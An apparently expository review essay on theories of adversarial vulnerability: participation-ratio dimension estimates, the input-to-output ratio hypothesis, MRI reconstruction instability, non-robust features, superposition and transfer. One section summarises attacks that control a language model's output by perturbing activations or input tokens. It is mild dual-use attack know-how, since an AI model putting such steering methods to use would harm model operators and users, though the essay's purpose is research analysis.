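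People's "cat" region also has full dimension. The usual budget rests on the assumption that people give the same label to every image within 8/255 of a cat photograph, so their region contains a small 3,072-dimensional cube around each photograph. The participation ratio wouldn't reflect this, because such small changes add very little variance. The figure of 10 for natural images describes how photographs spread out, and photographs are only a small part of the images people would call a cat.

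What the participation ratio does measure is the spread of the samples, and this depends on where the searches start. If a search stops after a tiny step, the sample is practically the static it started from. Uniform static varies equally in all D directions, and for N samples a standard random-matrix formula predicts a participation ratio of about

D / (1 + D/N).

With a million samples, that gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The reported figures for standard networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000, so static alone would have produced almost the same numbers. For standard CIFAR-10 networks, the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix cluster around 0.1, which is close to static's variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. Static would also explain why CLIP's random-letter prompt had the same dimension as real prompts.

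Dimension and distance therefore aren't independent measurements. When the searches barely move, the participation ratio has to be close to that of static, so the method itself produces one end of the correlation. In the most robust networks, the searches travel a distance of about 24, slightly farther than the typical distance between two random points. A low ratio there means that searches from different starting points finish at similar images. This is a real difference between networks, and it is interesting because the images show recognisable animals, but it doesn't show that the confident region is thin.

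Starting the searches from flat grey images or photographs would show how much the estimated dimension depends on starting from static. Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from photographs, but to compare distances. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from static, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using static to compare how far away networks' confident regions are, but it doesn't test the dimension estimates.

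The participation ratio doesn't measure volume either. A million tiny balls centred on random static images would have a ratio of about 3,063 while filling almost none of the cube. The radii in the simulation above were meant to match an estimate of the standard network's volume, but an ellipsoid with those radii has more than 10^250 times the volume of the entire cube. A more direct test would generate random static images and count how often the network classifies them as cats with over 90% confidence.

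### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The correlation across the 18 networks could also come from differences in confidence. Suppose one class's score exceeds each of the other nine by 5, which gives it a probability of about 94%. Halving all the scores reduces this to about 58%, below the threshold of 0.9, so the input is no longer in the perceptual manifold. But no input's label changes, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. Salvatore and colleagues report that standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust networks are only 60–70% confident on those they classify correctly. The threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, and searches have to go farther to reach it. Rescaling each network's scores so that all the networks are equally confident on photographs would remove this difference.

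Small gradients are another possible common cause. If a network's probabilities change slowly as the input moves, an attacker has to move the input farther to change the label, and a search has to move it farther to reach a probability of 0.9. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability to small changes closely follows gradient size. Robustness, distance and spread could vary together for this reason, even if dimension had no effect of its own.

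The sampling also differed somewhat between networks. Some searches, mostly in the more robust networks, succeeded only with added noise or momentum, and the searches failed altogether for two combinations of network and class.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices of input space through training images and searched each slice for inputs that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if slices need d* dimensions to reliably reach a class, the class's effective dimension is D − d*. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, this was over 3,000 for all ten classes. More accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted images, had higher effective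 dimensions.

The two results are compatible because resisting ordinary image corruption is different from resisting an attacker, and the two methods measure different things. Effective dimension depends on a region's size relative to its distance from the starting image. For a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R away, it is roughly D × (r/R)², although every such ball has D dimensions. A small ball nearby and a large one far away can have the same effective dimension, so this measure also can't show whether a region is within the distance an attacker is allowed to move the image.

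Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of the 18 networks was trained to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold, yet the robust ones have one. This makes the correlation more striking, but it also means the researchers never varied dimension separately from other properties. To test the causal claim, one would train otherwise similar networks to reduce the spread of the inputs they classify confidently, hold gradient size and confidence on photographs fixed, and then measure robust accuracy.

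## Does having fewer outputs than inputs cause the vulnerability?

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores, and an ImageNet classifier turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, hypothesises that this mismatch is a key reason image classifiers are vulnerable. If a high-dimensional space is divided among few classes, regions of every class should lie near almost every point, so a small change to the input should be enough to reach any of them. Vulnerability should then fall as the number of outputs grows relative to the number of inputs.

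### Regions that meet and regions that are near

Linear scores illustrate part of the idea. Ten classes have equal scores where nine equations hold, so in a 3,072-dimensional input space all ten regions can meet along a set of dimension 3,063. On a line, usually no more than two regions meet at any point. Fort therefore expects the regions of all classes to be neighbours when there are no more classes than dimensions.

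But the boundary between two regions can be far from every photograph. For example, the classifier that looks only at the first coordinate has two labels, yet the usual perturbation budget is too small to fool it on most inputs, however many dimensions the input has.

The number of labels also affects targeted and untargeted attacks in opposite ways. Merging a fixed ImageNet network's 1,000 labels into "animal" and "not an animal" removes the boundaries between dog breeds and adds no new ones, so for an untargeted attack, the nearest wrong label can't get closer and may get much farther away. A targeted attack gets easier, because any of the old non-animal labels now counts as "not an animal". The hypothesis therefore holds for targeted attacks on a fixed network but not for untargeted ones. A network retrained on the two merged labels might behave differently.

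The ratio of inputs to outputs also cannot explain why networks that do the same task differ in robustness. The CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all have the same ratio but differ widely in robust accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed the ratio by enlarging the images, but their results support the hypothesis only if one measures the adversarial perturbation per pixel rather than by its total length.

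### One perturbation for many images

Fort first tested how many images a single perturbation can attack at once. In *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023), adding one perturbation to many different images makes the network assign each image its own randomly chosen label. With an ImageNet network and 224 by 224 pixel images, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. Images of random static were as easy to attack as photographs.

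Fort uses this to estimate how many regions surround each image. Suppose an attacker can reach N regions from each image, and their labels are random and unrelated from one image to the next. A given perturbation then has a chance of 1/K^n of producing the right labels for all n images, where K is the number of classes. Success therefore requires N to be at least about K^n, which gives

n = log N / log K.

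With 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is 10^300. Fort concludes that a defender can't add all these regions to the training set with correct labels.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of random labels, and the result has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose each image's scores respond linearly to the perturbation, with a different gradient for each image. Setting all 999 score differences for n images then means solving 999 × n equations. The attacker can adjust 150,528 pixel values, which is generally enough for up to 150 images. This may be close to 160 only by coincidence, since the attacker just needs each image's target label to score highest and doesn't need exact score differences. But the calculation shows that controlling this many labels doesn't require 10^300 separate regions.

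Both the linear calculation and Fort's later scaling law suggest that the number of images should grow in proportion to D. Fort instead found, "by visual inspection alone", that it grew linearly with the logarithm of the resolution, and so with the logarithm of D. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies D by 49 but the logarithm of the resolution by only about 1.6. The experiment may understate the growth, because it counted successes in a fixed batch of 1,024 images after a limited search. Still, the result doesn't fit a simple ratio of inputs to outputs.

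Vulnerability also changed in two experiments that kept the numbers of inputs and classes the same, so those numbers aren't enough to predict it. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack in this way than the same network trained on the real labels. Averaging the scores of several small networks made the attack harder.

### Language models as maps between large spaces

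Image classifiers rarely have more than a few thousand classes, so Fort turned to language models, which can have far more possible outputs. The vector for each input token has d numbers, called activations, and each new token comes from a vocabulary of V tokens. There are therefore V^t possible continuations of t tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,304, there are about 10^113 continuations of 24 tokens.

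Fort's attacker changes the vectors of the first a tokens to make the model write a particular random sequence. The longest sequence that succeeds half the time grows in proportion to a. Fort calls the number of output tokens controlled per input vector the attack multiplier, κ. Using only a fraction f of each vector, or making one perturbation work for n different texts at once, reduces control as one would expect:

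t = κ × f × a / n.

Counting bits gives a formula for κ. If each number in a vector has p bits, the attacker controls a × d × p bits. Choosing t tokens takes t × log2 V bits. Suppose that fixing each output bit takes χ input bits, a quantity Fort calls attack resistance. Then a × d × p = χ × t × log2 V, and dividing by a gives

κ = t/a = d × p / (χ × log2 V).

For example, the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, has vectors of 512 16-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits per vector. One output token takes log2 50,304 = 15.6 bits. Fort measured a multiplier of 24.2, so one vector controls about 24.2 × 15.6 = 378 output bits, and the resistance is 8,192/378 = 21.7. If every input bit could fix one output bit, the multiplier would be about 525.

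| Model | Parameters | d | Multiplier κ | Input bits per output bit χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
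| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort's abstract gives a resistance between about 16 and 25 over two orders of magnitude of model size. The five Pythia models roughly fit that range, at 15.0 to 25.0, but the full set of eight models, from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, ranges from 15 to 49. Phi-1 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model have vectors of the same length and almost the same vocabulary, yet their multipliers differ by a factor of three. The largest Pythia model also has a lower multiplier than the next largest, despite its longer vectors. Dimension matters, but something about the models' training or design matters about as much.

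Fort writes that a vector of 512 16-bit numbers has 2^2,048 possible values, but the correct figure is 2^8,192, which the table uses. Sixteen bits is also only the storage format, and the useful precision may be lower. If the model could distinguish only 16 levels of each number, the useful precision would be four bits and the smallest Pythia model's resistance would be 5.4. It is safer to count the numbers needed to control one output token, which is about 21 in that model and between 15 and 48 across all eight models.

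Control also depends on how far the target is from the attacked vector in the text. In the smallest Pythia model, putting 100 unrelated tokens between them did not weaken control. With 2,000 tokens, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens, a third of the original number, even though the input and output dimensions were the same.

### Replacing tokens instead of vectors

An ordinary user can choose a model's input tokens but not its activation vectors. A token carries only 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 for an activation vector in the smallest Pythia model. If the resistance were the same for tokens and activation vectors, an attacker would need about 22 input tokens to control one output token, but Fort needed about eight.

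Vectors are therefore about 200 times as powerful as tokens in this model, and counting in bits reduces the difference to a factor of 2.6. That is good agreement for such a crude theory, though Fort claims in the introduction that the agreement is "within a factor of 2", which is not quite right. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because a better search would lower the measured resistance for tokens, vectors, or both.

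Later work on compressing text found similar growth. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trains input vectors so that an unchanged language model can reproduce a given text. The length of text the model could reproduce grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also gets models to reproduce texts word for word from a single learned vector. These figures aren't directly comparable with Fort's, because his targets were random sequences, whereas a model can partly predict ordinary text without the vectors.

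The compression results suggest that Fort's law mainly measures how much information an input vector can carry. Any model, robust or not, must have some limit of this kind, because it can't produce more than 2^B different outputs from a B-bit input.

### Control without a size limit

Neither of Fort's experiments used a small perturbation budget. The attacks on language models had no size limit, and Fort left limited perturbations to future work. In the image experiments, the largest change to a pixel was smaller at higher resolutions, but Fort describes it as still "pretty large" compared with 8/255.

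Controlling a model's output is different from fooling it with an imperceptible change. Someone who can change an image without limit can make even a perfect classifier answer "dog" by replacing the image with a photograph of a dog. Similarly, a model that follows instructions will write almost any sentence a user asks it to repeat. So a large multiplier shows that inputs have a lot of influence over outputs, but not that ordinary inputs lie close to ones the model gets wrong.

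More outputs also make Fort's task harder for a reason unrelated to robustness. His attacker has to get every token right, so each additional token adds a condition. By contrast, an untargeted attacker needs to change only one token, and a longer output offers more tokens to change. A proper test of the hypothesis would vary the number of outputs at a fixed budget and measure both targeted and untargeted attacks.

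### Regressors with more outputs than inputs

Medical imaging provides a test because some of its networks have more outputs than inputs. An MRI scanner measures some of an image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Measuring fewer coefficients makes the scan faster, and a network can then reconstruct the full image. The network receives D measurements y = Ax, where A describes the scanner, and returns an image x with m pixels. Since D is smaller than m, these networks should be robust if having fewer outputs than inputs causes the vulnerability.

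Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT scans and found that networks can be vulnerable even when they produce more pixels than they receive measurements. Three of the networks, for MRI scanners with a single receiver coil, had between 20% and 60% as many measurements as pixels. In two of these, barely visible changes caused severe errors in the reconstruction. Some errors looked like plausible anatomy, which a doctor might not recognise as false. Established methods that don't use learning remained accurate on the same perturbed inputs.

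The networks failed in other ways too. One trained only on pictures of ellipses erased all the letters and card symbols the researchers added to an image. Another reproduced such symbols well without having been trained on them, but was highly sensitive to tiny perturbations. Three networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they had been trained on.

Antun and colleagues call this paradoxical. A classifier's output has to jump from one label to another somewhere, but stable methods for reconstructing images already exist, and their output varies continuously with the measurements.

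### The null space

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces the instability to the null space of A, the set of changes to an image that don't affect the measurements. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, m is 65,536. If the scanner takes a quarter as many measurements, D is 16,384 and the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

Suppose a network reconstructs two images, x and x′, each with an error of less than η, and that their measurements differ by at most η. The two reconstructions must then be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart. The output therefore changes at least

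(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

times as much as the input. In one of their examples, x′ is x with a small tumour added. The tumour has a length of 0.4 as a change to the image but changes the measurements by only 0.0056. A network that reconstructs both images to within 0.0056 has to amplify some changes in its input about 70 times. A tiny perturbation can then add a tumour to the reconstruction of a healthy patient or remove one from that of a sick patient.

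This argument applies to any reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a network. The established method in the example was stable but didn't show the tumour, because the measurements contain almost no information about it and no stable method can reconstruct it from them. The work's original subtitle called deep learning for these problems "typically unstable". *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) records that when *SIAM Review* published the work in 2025, the subtitle referred to an accuracy–stability trade-off.

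The null space is a serious problem for the hypothesis that having fewer outputs than inputs causes the vulnerability. It exists because the inputs outnumber the outputs, and adding outputs can shrink it, but its size doesn't determine the damage. The damage depends on whether likely images differ along its dimensions, so one such dimension is enough, while thousands of others do no harm.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that harmful perturbations fill small balls, so random noise has some chance of producing one. But a small ball in 16,384 dimensions can have a negligible probability, so the proof is weak evidence of a practical danger. Their experiment is more worrying because the worst of 100 random noise patterns put a false dark area in a heart scan, and a single new random pattern also caused visible damage.

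### Can trained networks be stable?

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) reply that instability isn't typical of well-trained networks. They object that Antun and colleagues designed perturbations only against networks, then tried the same ones on established methods. A fair comparison requires a separate attack on each method.

They therefore attacked more than 25 networks and total-variation minimisation, an established method that favours images with few abrupt changes. In every setting, they found networks that were at least as robust as the established method under l2-limited attacks. One setting used real knee scans, with 17,178 measurements for 102,400 pixels. On simulated images of ellipses, perturbations of up to 3% of the measurements' length caused almost no visible errors. Larger perturbations produced false ellipses, but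 the established method produced the same ones from the same measurements.

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of the earlier instability to training on noise-free measurements. One of their own network designs became unstable when trained without noise, but not when trained with it. Noise-free training can't explain all of the earlier instability, though. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise, but Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks, was trained with it.

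The two sides conflict less than their titles suggest, because the theorem applies only to a network that accurately reconstructs images that produce nearly identical measurements, and training with noise discourages this. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) draws a similar distinction. It acknowledges that highly accurate reconstruction is often unstable even with very little noise, but shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise level when that level is high.

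Another result from Genzel and colleagues shows that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine robustness. They changed which Fourier coefficients the scanner measured, from a radial pattern to vertical lines. The new pattern had more measurements, about 23% of the pixel count instead of 17%, but both the network and the established method became less robust. Vertical features in the image were now closer to the null space.

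The best evidence for the original hypothesis comes from a test that reconstructed MNIST digits from 300 measurements, then passed the 784-pixel images to a classifier with ten possible labels. Small perturbations made the classifier return the wrong label even when the reconstruction was stable and people could still read the digit. The same measurements therefore gave a robust result with 784 outputs and a vulnerable one with ten.

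Genzel and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change in the image can flip the label. One could test which explanation is right by replacing the classifier with a regressor that returns a single number, such as the slant of the digit. Small perturbations should still produce large errors if having few outputs is the cause, but mostly small errors if the boundary is the cause.

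## Are adversarial perturbations made of features the network has learned?

Photographs of deer may contain faint patterns that people never notice but that predict the label "deer" well. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. An attacker who makes the network classify a cat as a deer may therefore have added one of these deer patterns to the picture of the cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial vulnerability arises this way, though not necessarily only this way.

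### Useful but not robust

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative.

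If f is a linear feature, an attacker with budget epsilon can lower y × f(x) by epsilon times the dual norm of the weights. Suppose f measures an image's position along one direction, divided by the data's standard deviation s along that direction. Under an l2 budget, the attacker can lower y × f(x) by epsilon/s. The average of y × f(x) can't exceed 1, so the feature is non-robust whenever s is less than epsilon, even if it predicts the label perfectly. Tanay and Griffin attributed classifiers' reliance on such low-variance directions to overfitting, but the directions could also contain a real signal.

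### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test for such a signal, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then used it to perturb each training image towards the next class on the list and relabelled the image as that class. For example, they perturbed every cat towards "deer" and labelled it "deer". The l2 budget was 0.5, which is only about two brightness steps per pixel value when spread evenly, so to a person all the new labels look wrong.

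They then trained a new network on these images alone. It labeled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never seen a cat labeled "cat". In a similar test with nine groups of ImageNet classes and a budget of 3, accuracy was 64.4%. Choosing the target labels at random, instead of always using the next class, raised the two accuracies to 63.3% and 87.9%.

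In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave only robust features in the data. For each photograph, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the photograph, then gave the altered image the photograph's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 21.85% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, but less than a third as much as adversarial training.

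### Leaks, distillation and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contain faint traces of visible features. When labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to the label, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a relation. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features and trained on the randomly labelled set reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images. The correct figure for comparison is 63.3%, which means the leak explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. Goh uses 88%, which is the ImageNet figure.

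The leak doesn't explain the experiment with shifted labels, where Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%. The visible features in that experiment strongly indicate the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7%. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, a form of distillation.

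In their reply, printed with Wallace's comment, Ilyas and colleagues agree that distillation occurs but say that it passes useful features between the networks. A half-trained network that associates green with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. The reply is convincing for the shifted labels. Without perturbations, a network trained on those images would learn only the rule that cats are deer, so any information about the correct labels has to come from the perturbations.

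In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that contain no such information. His attack pushes one network towards the target label while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data, at the correct label. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table gives each new network's accuracy on normal test images, measured against both the correct and the shifted labels.

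| Perturbations in the training images | Budget | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Ilyas and colleagues | l2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Made with a robust network, Ilyas and colleagues | l2, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary, Nakkiran | l2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary, Nakkiran | l-infinity, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, Nakkiran | l2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
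| Non-transferring, Nakkiran | l-infinity, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, as Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply. They also claim that their networks relied more on the hidden features than on the visible ones. This holds in their own experiment (43.7% against 16.2%), but Nakkiran's ordinary l-infinity attack gave the opposite result, so which features a network relies on more depends on the set-up.

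Nakkiran also shows that vulnerability can arise even when the data contain no fragile signal. He trained a network to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values of about +1 and −1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. The network was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

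Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because any robust feature can be turned into one that meets it. One can take any robust feature and add a large multiple of a coordinate that is zero throughout the data. The new feature has the same value as the original on every real image, so it is just as useful, but an attacker can easily reverse it by changing that coordinate. Ilyas and colleagues concede a similar point but argue that features of this artificial kind couldn't have taught a new network to classify normal images, a claim that Shamir and colleagues dispute.

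### An explanation without hidden patterns

In the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary runs just above or below the sheet of real images, so the perturbations need not contain any pattern found in photographs. Suppose the first network's boundary passes 0.01 below the pictures of cats and 0.01 above the pictures of guacamole. The attack moves every cat picture down by 0.02 and every guacamole picture up by 0.02, and the experimenter swaps the labels.

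The new network therefore trains on cats at a height of −0.02 labeled "guacamole" and guacamole at +0.02 labeled "cat". Shamir and colleagues argue that its boundary first clings to these shifted images, then bends 0.01 back toward height zero to get the labels right. It ends up 0.01 below the original position of the cats and 0.01 above that of the guacamole, almost where the first network's boundary was. An unaltered cat, at height zero, is therefore on the "cat" side.

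They say that this need not contradict the account by Ilyas and colleagues, but the two accounts differ about what a perturbation contains. In the sheet picture, all real images have the same height, so height can't help to classify them. Nakkiran's results are hard to explain with this picture. He describes his perturbations as an attempt to step only off the manifold, and if the attempt worked, a network trained on them should have recovered the first network's boundary, but it didn't. However, he doesn't measure how far the perturbations leave the manifold. Thousands of directions also lead off it, so the direction that corresponds to height may differ between two networks.

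### More features than dimensions

Both accounts treat the network as a function of its input, while another explanation starts from the hidden layers. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a direction in a hidden layer. For example, the more fur a picture shows, the farther the layer's activations lie along the "fur" direction. A layer with m units can have only m perpendicular directions. If few features are active at once, a network can store more than m of them by using directions that aren't all perpendicular, which is called superposition.

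If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the network reads feature j as

a_j + the sum over all other features of a_i × (v_i·v_j).

The second part is interference, which disappears when the directions are perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71). An input with strengths (1, 0, 0) gives the hidden point (1, 0) and readings of 1, 0 and −0.71. The active feature has the largest reading, and this is also true when either of the other features is active alone.

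To give feature 2 a higher reading than feature 1, an attacker should change each feature's strength in proportion to the inner product of its direction with v2 − v1. These products are −1, 1 and 1.41, so feature 3 changes most, even though it is unrelated to the other two. Changing the strengths by a quarter of these products gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.35) and a hidden point of (0.5, 0.5). Features 1 and 2 now both have a reading of 0.5, although feature 1 is still by far the strongest in the input. This change has an l2 length of 0.5. If the three directions were perpendicular, a tie would require a change of length 0.71, and features 1 and 2 would have equal strengths in the input.

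Overlap alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed, however. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each reading is 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the sum of all three strengths. The strongest feature then always has the largest reading, so no attack can make the classifier wrong.

### Tests of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy models compress many features into a few hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. When the features were sparser, the models stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable to adversarial examples. A linear calculation gives one reason. If n directions are evenly spread in m dimensions, the l2 change needed to shift one reading by a given amount shrinks by a factor of √(n/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.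 Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They repeated the toy experiment with 100 features in 20 hidden units and found the same trend, apart from a dip where the features form opposite pairs. They also tested whether making a model more robust affects superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the ordinary model they examined had twice as much average interference as its robust counterpart.

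They could not control superposition in a real network, so they compared ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features and should do worse when features overlap more. Reconstruction improved as the networks' robustness increased.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but the work on non-robust features suggests another. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so its layers have less to represent. That might also count as less superposition, but the network would be more robust because it dropped those patterns, not because its features overlapped less.

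In their other test, they counted active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, normal images activated 126 on average and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. The fast gradient sign method, which also fools undefended networks, raised the count only to 128. This result fits poorly with the idea that attacks in general work by activating many interfering features, at least in this stage.

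*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) uses a task in which the correct label can be recomputed after every attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those given by the formula in the example above, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

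We should expect the match because the main toy network is linear. The formula just gives the gradient of the difference between two scores, and projected gradient descent follows that gradient. The absence of adversarial examples without compression is better evidence for the claim that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, though the evenly spaced example shows that some arrangements of features are harmless.

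They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they measured how the attack changed the score of each class other than the original and the target, and how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack's direction. The correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.

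Some of this trend follows from the geometry. In a two-dimensional layer, any successful attack has to move the hidden point in roughly the same direction, so its effects on the other classes must follow the overlaps between class directions. Such overlap also can't be the general cause of adversarial examples. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often have hundreds of dimensions for their ten classes, which is enough for the class directions to be perpendicular, yet attacks can reduce their accuracy to zero. Features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

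### Why attacks transfer

Each account also has to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't fool other networks and networks learn nothing useful from training on them.

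*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) looked for sets of perpendicular perturbations whose combinations are also adversarial. The subspaces spanned by these perturbations overlapped substantially between models, which the paper identified as one reason adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions are non-robust features. The linear account would also predict this overlap for networks with similar gradients, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

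More specifically, superposition predicts that two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same best attack, even if their hidden units look different, because rotating all the directions in a hidden layer leaves their inner products unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the input features were active together. When the features were independent, networks arranged them differently in each training run, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Correlating the features in pairs raised this to 33%. Correlations that linked all the classes in a ring made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

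Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start from a different puzzle. Adversarial examples made with an inaccurate network still fool accurate ones fairly often, which is odd if transfer requires similar decision boundaries. Their model of a two-class network multiplies two functions. One is positive near one class and negative near the other. The other depends only on the distance d from the network's approximation of the data manifold:

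(r − d) / (r + d).

This multiplier is 1 on the approximate manifold, zero at distance r and negative beyond that. With r = 0.1, it is 0.33 at a distance of 0.05 and −0.2 at a distance of 0.15. Moving an image more than r away therefore reverses its label. Two networks can assign classes differently but approximate the manifold's shape similarly, and the same step off the manifold can then make both misclassify an image.

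This explains the puzzle, but it also seems to predict that random noise should fool a network about as easily as an attack does, since noise also moves an image almost straight off the manifold. Szegedy and colleagues found that noise fools networks less easily. Chen and Liu's model can fit this result only if the network's approximation of the manifold is much thicker in most directions than in the few that attacks use.

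### Gradients that people can read

The gradient with respect to the input can be displayed as a picture. For ordinary networks it tends to look like noise, whereas for adversarially trained networks it often shows recognisable parts of the object. Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The usual classifier divides the difference between the class averages in each direction by the variance in that direction, so low-variance directions get large weights. Adversarial training behaves as if a variance of v were instead

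v/2 + t + √(t × v + v²/4),

where t grows with the budget.

Suppose the class averages are at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier's weights are 1 and 10, and its gradient is 79 degrees away from the line between the class averages. With t = 0.1, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the angle falls to 35 degrees. The gradient is now closer to the direction from one class to the other, so it looks more like the difference between them.

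Shamir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model. In their model, once adversarial training has deepened the dimples, the shortest path across the boundary no longer runs straight off the manifold, so the gradient has a larger component along the manifold. Bordt and colleagues (2023) studied gradients that align with the data manifold, and *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that off-manifold robustness explains this alignment.

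Any gradient is the sum of a part tangent to the manifold and a part normal to it. A short step off the manifold can change the score by up to the step's length times the size of the normal part, so if a network barely responds to such steps, the normal part must be small. The rest of the gradient is tangent, so following it leads to another plausible picture, and the change should make sense to people. In 3,072 dimensions with a 20-dimensional manifold, the tangent part of a random gradient is only about 8% as long as the whole gradient, so the normal part has to shrink about twelvefold before the two parts are equal.

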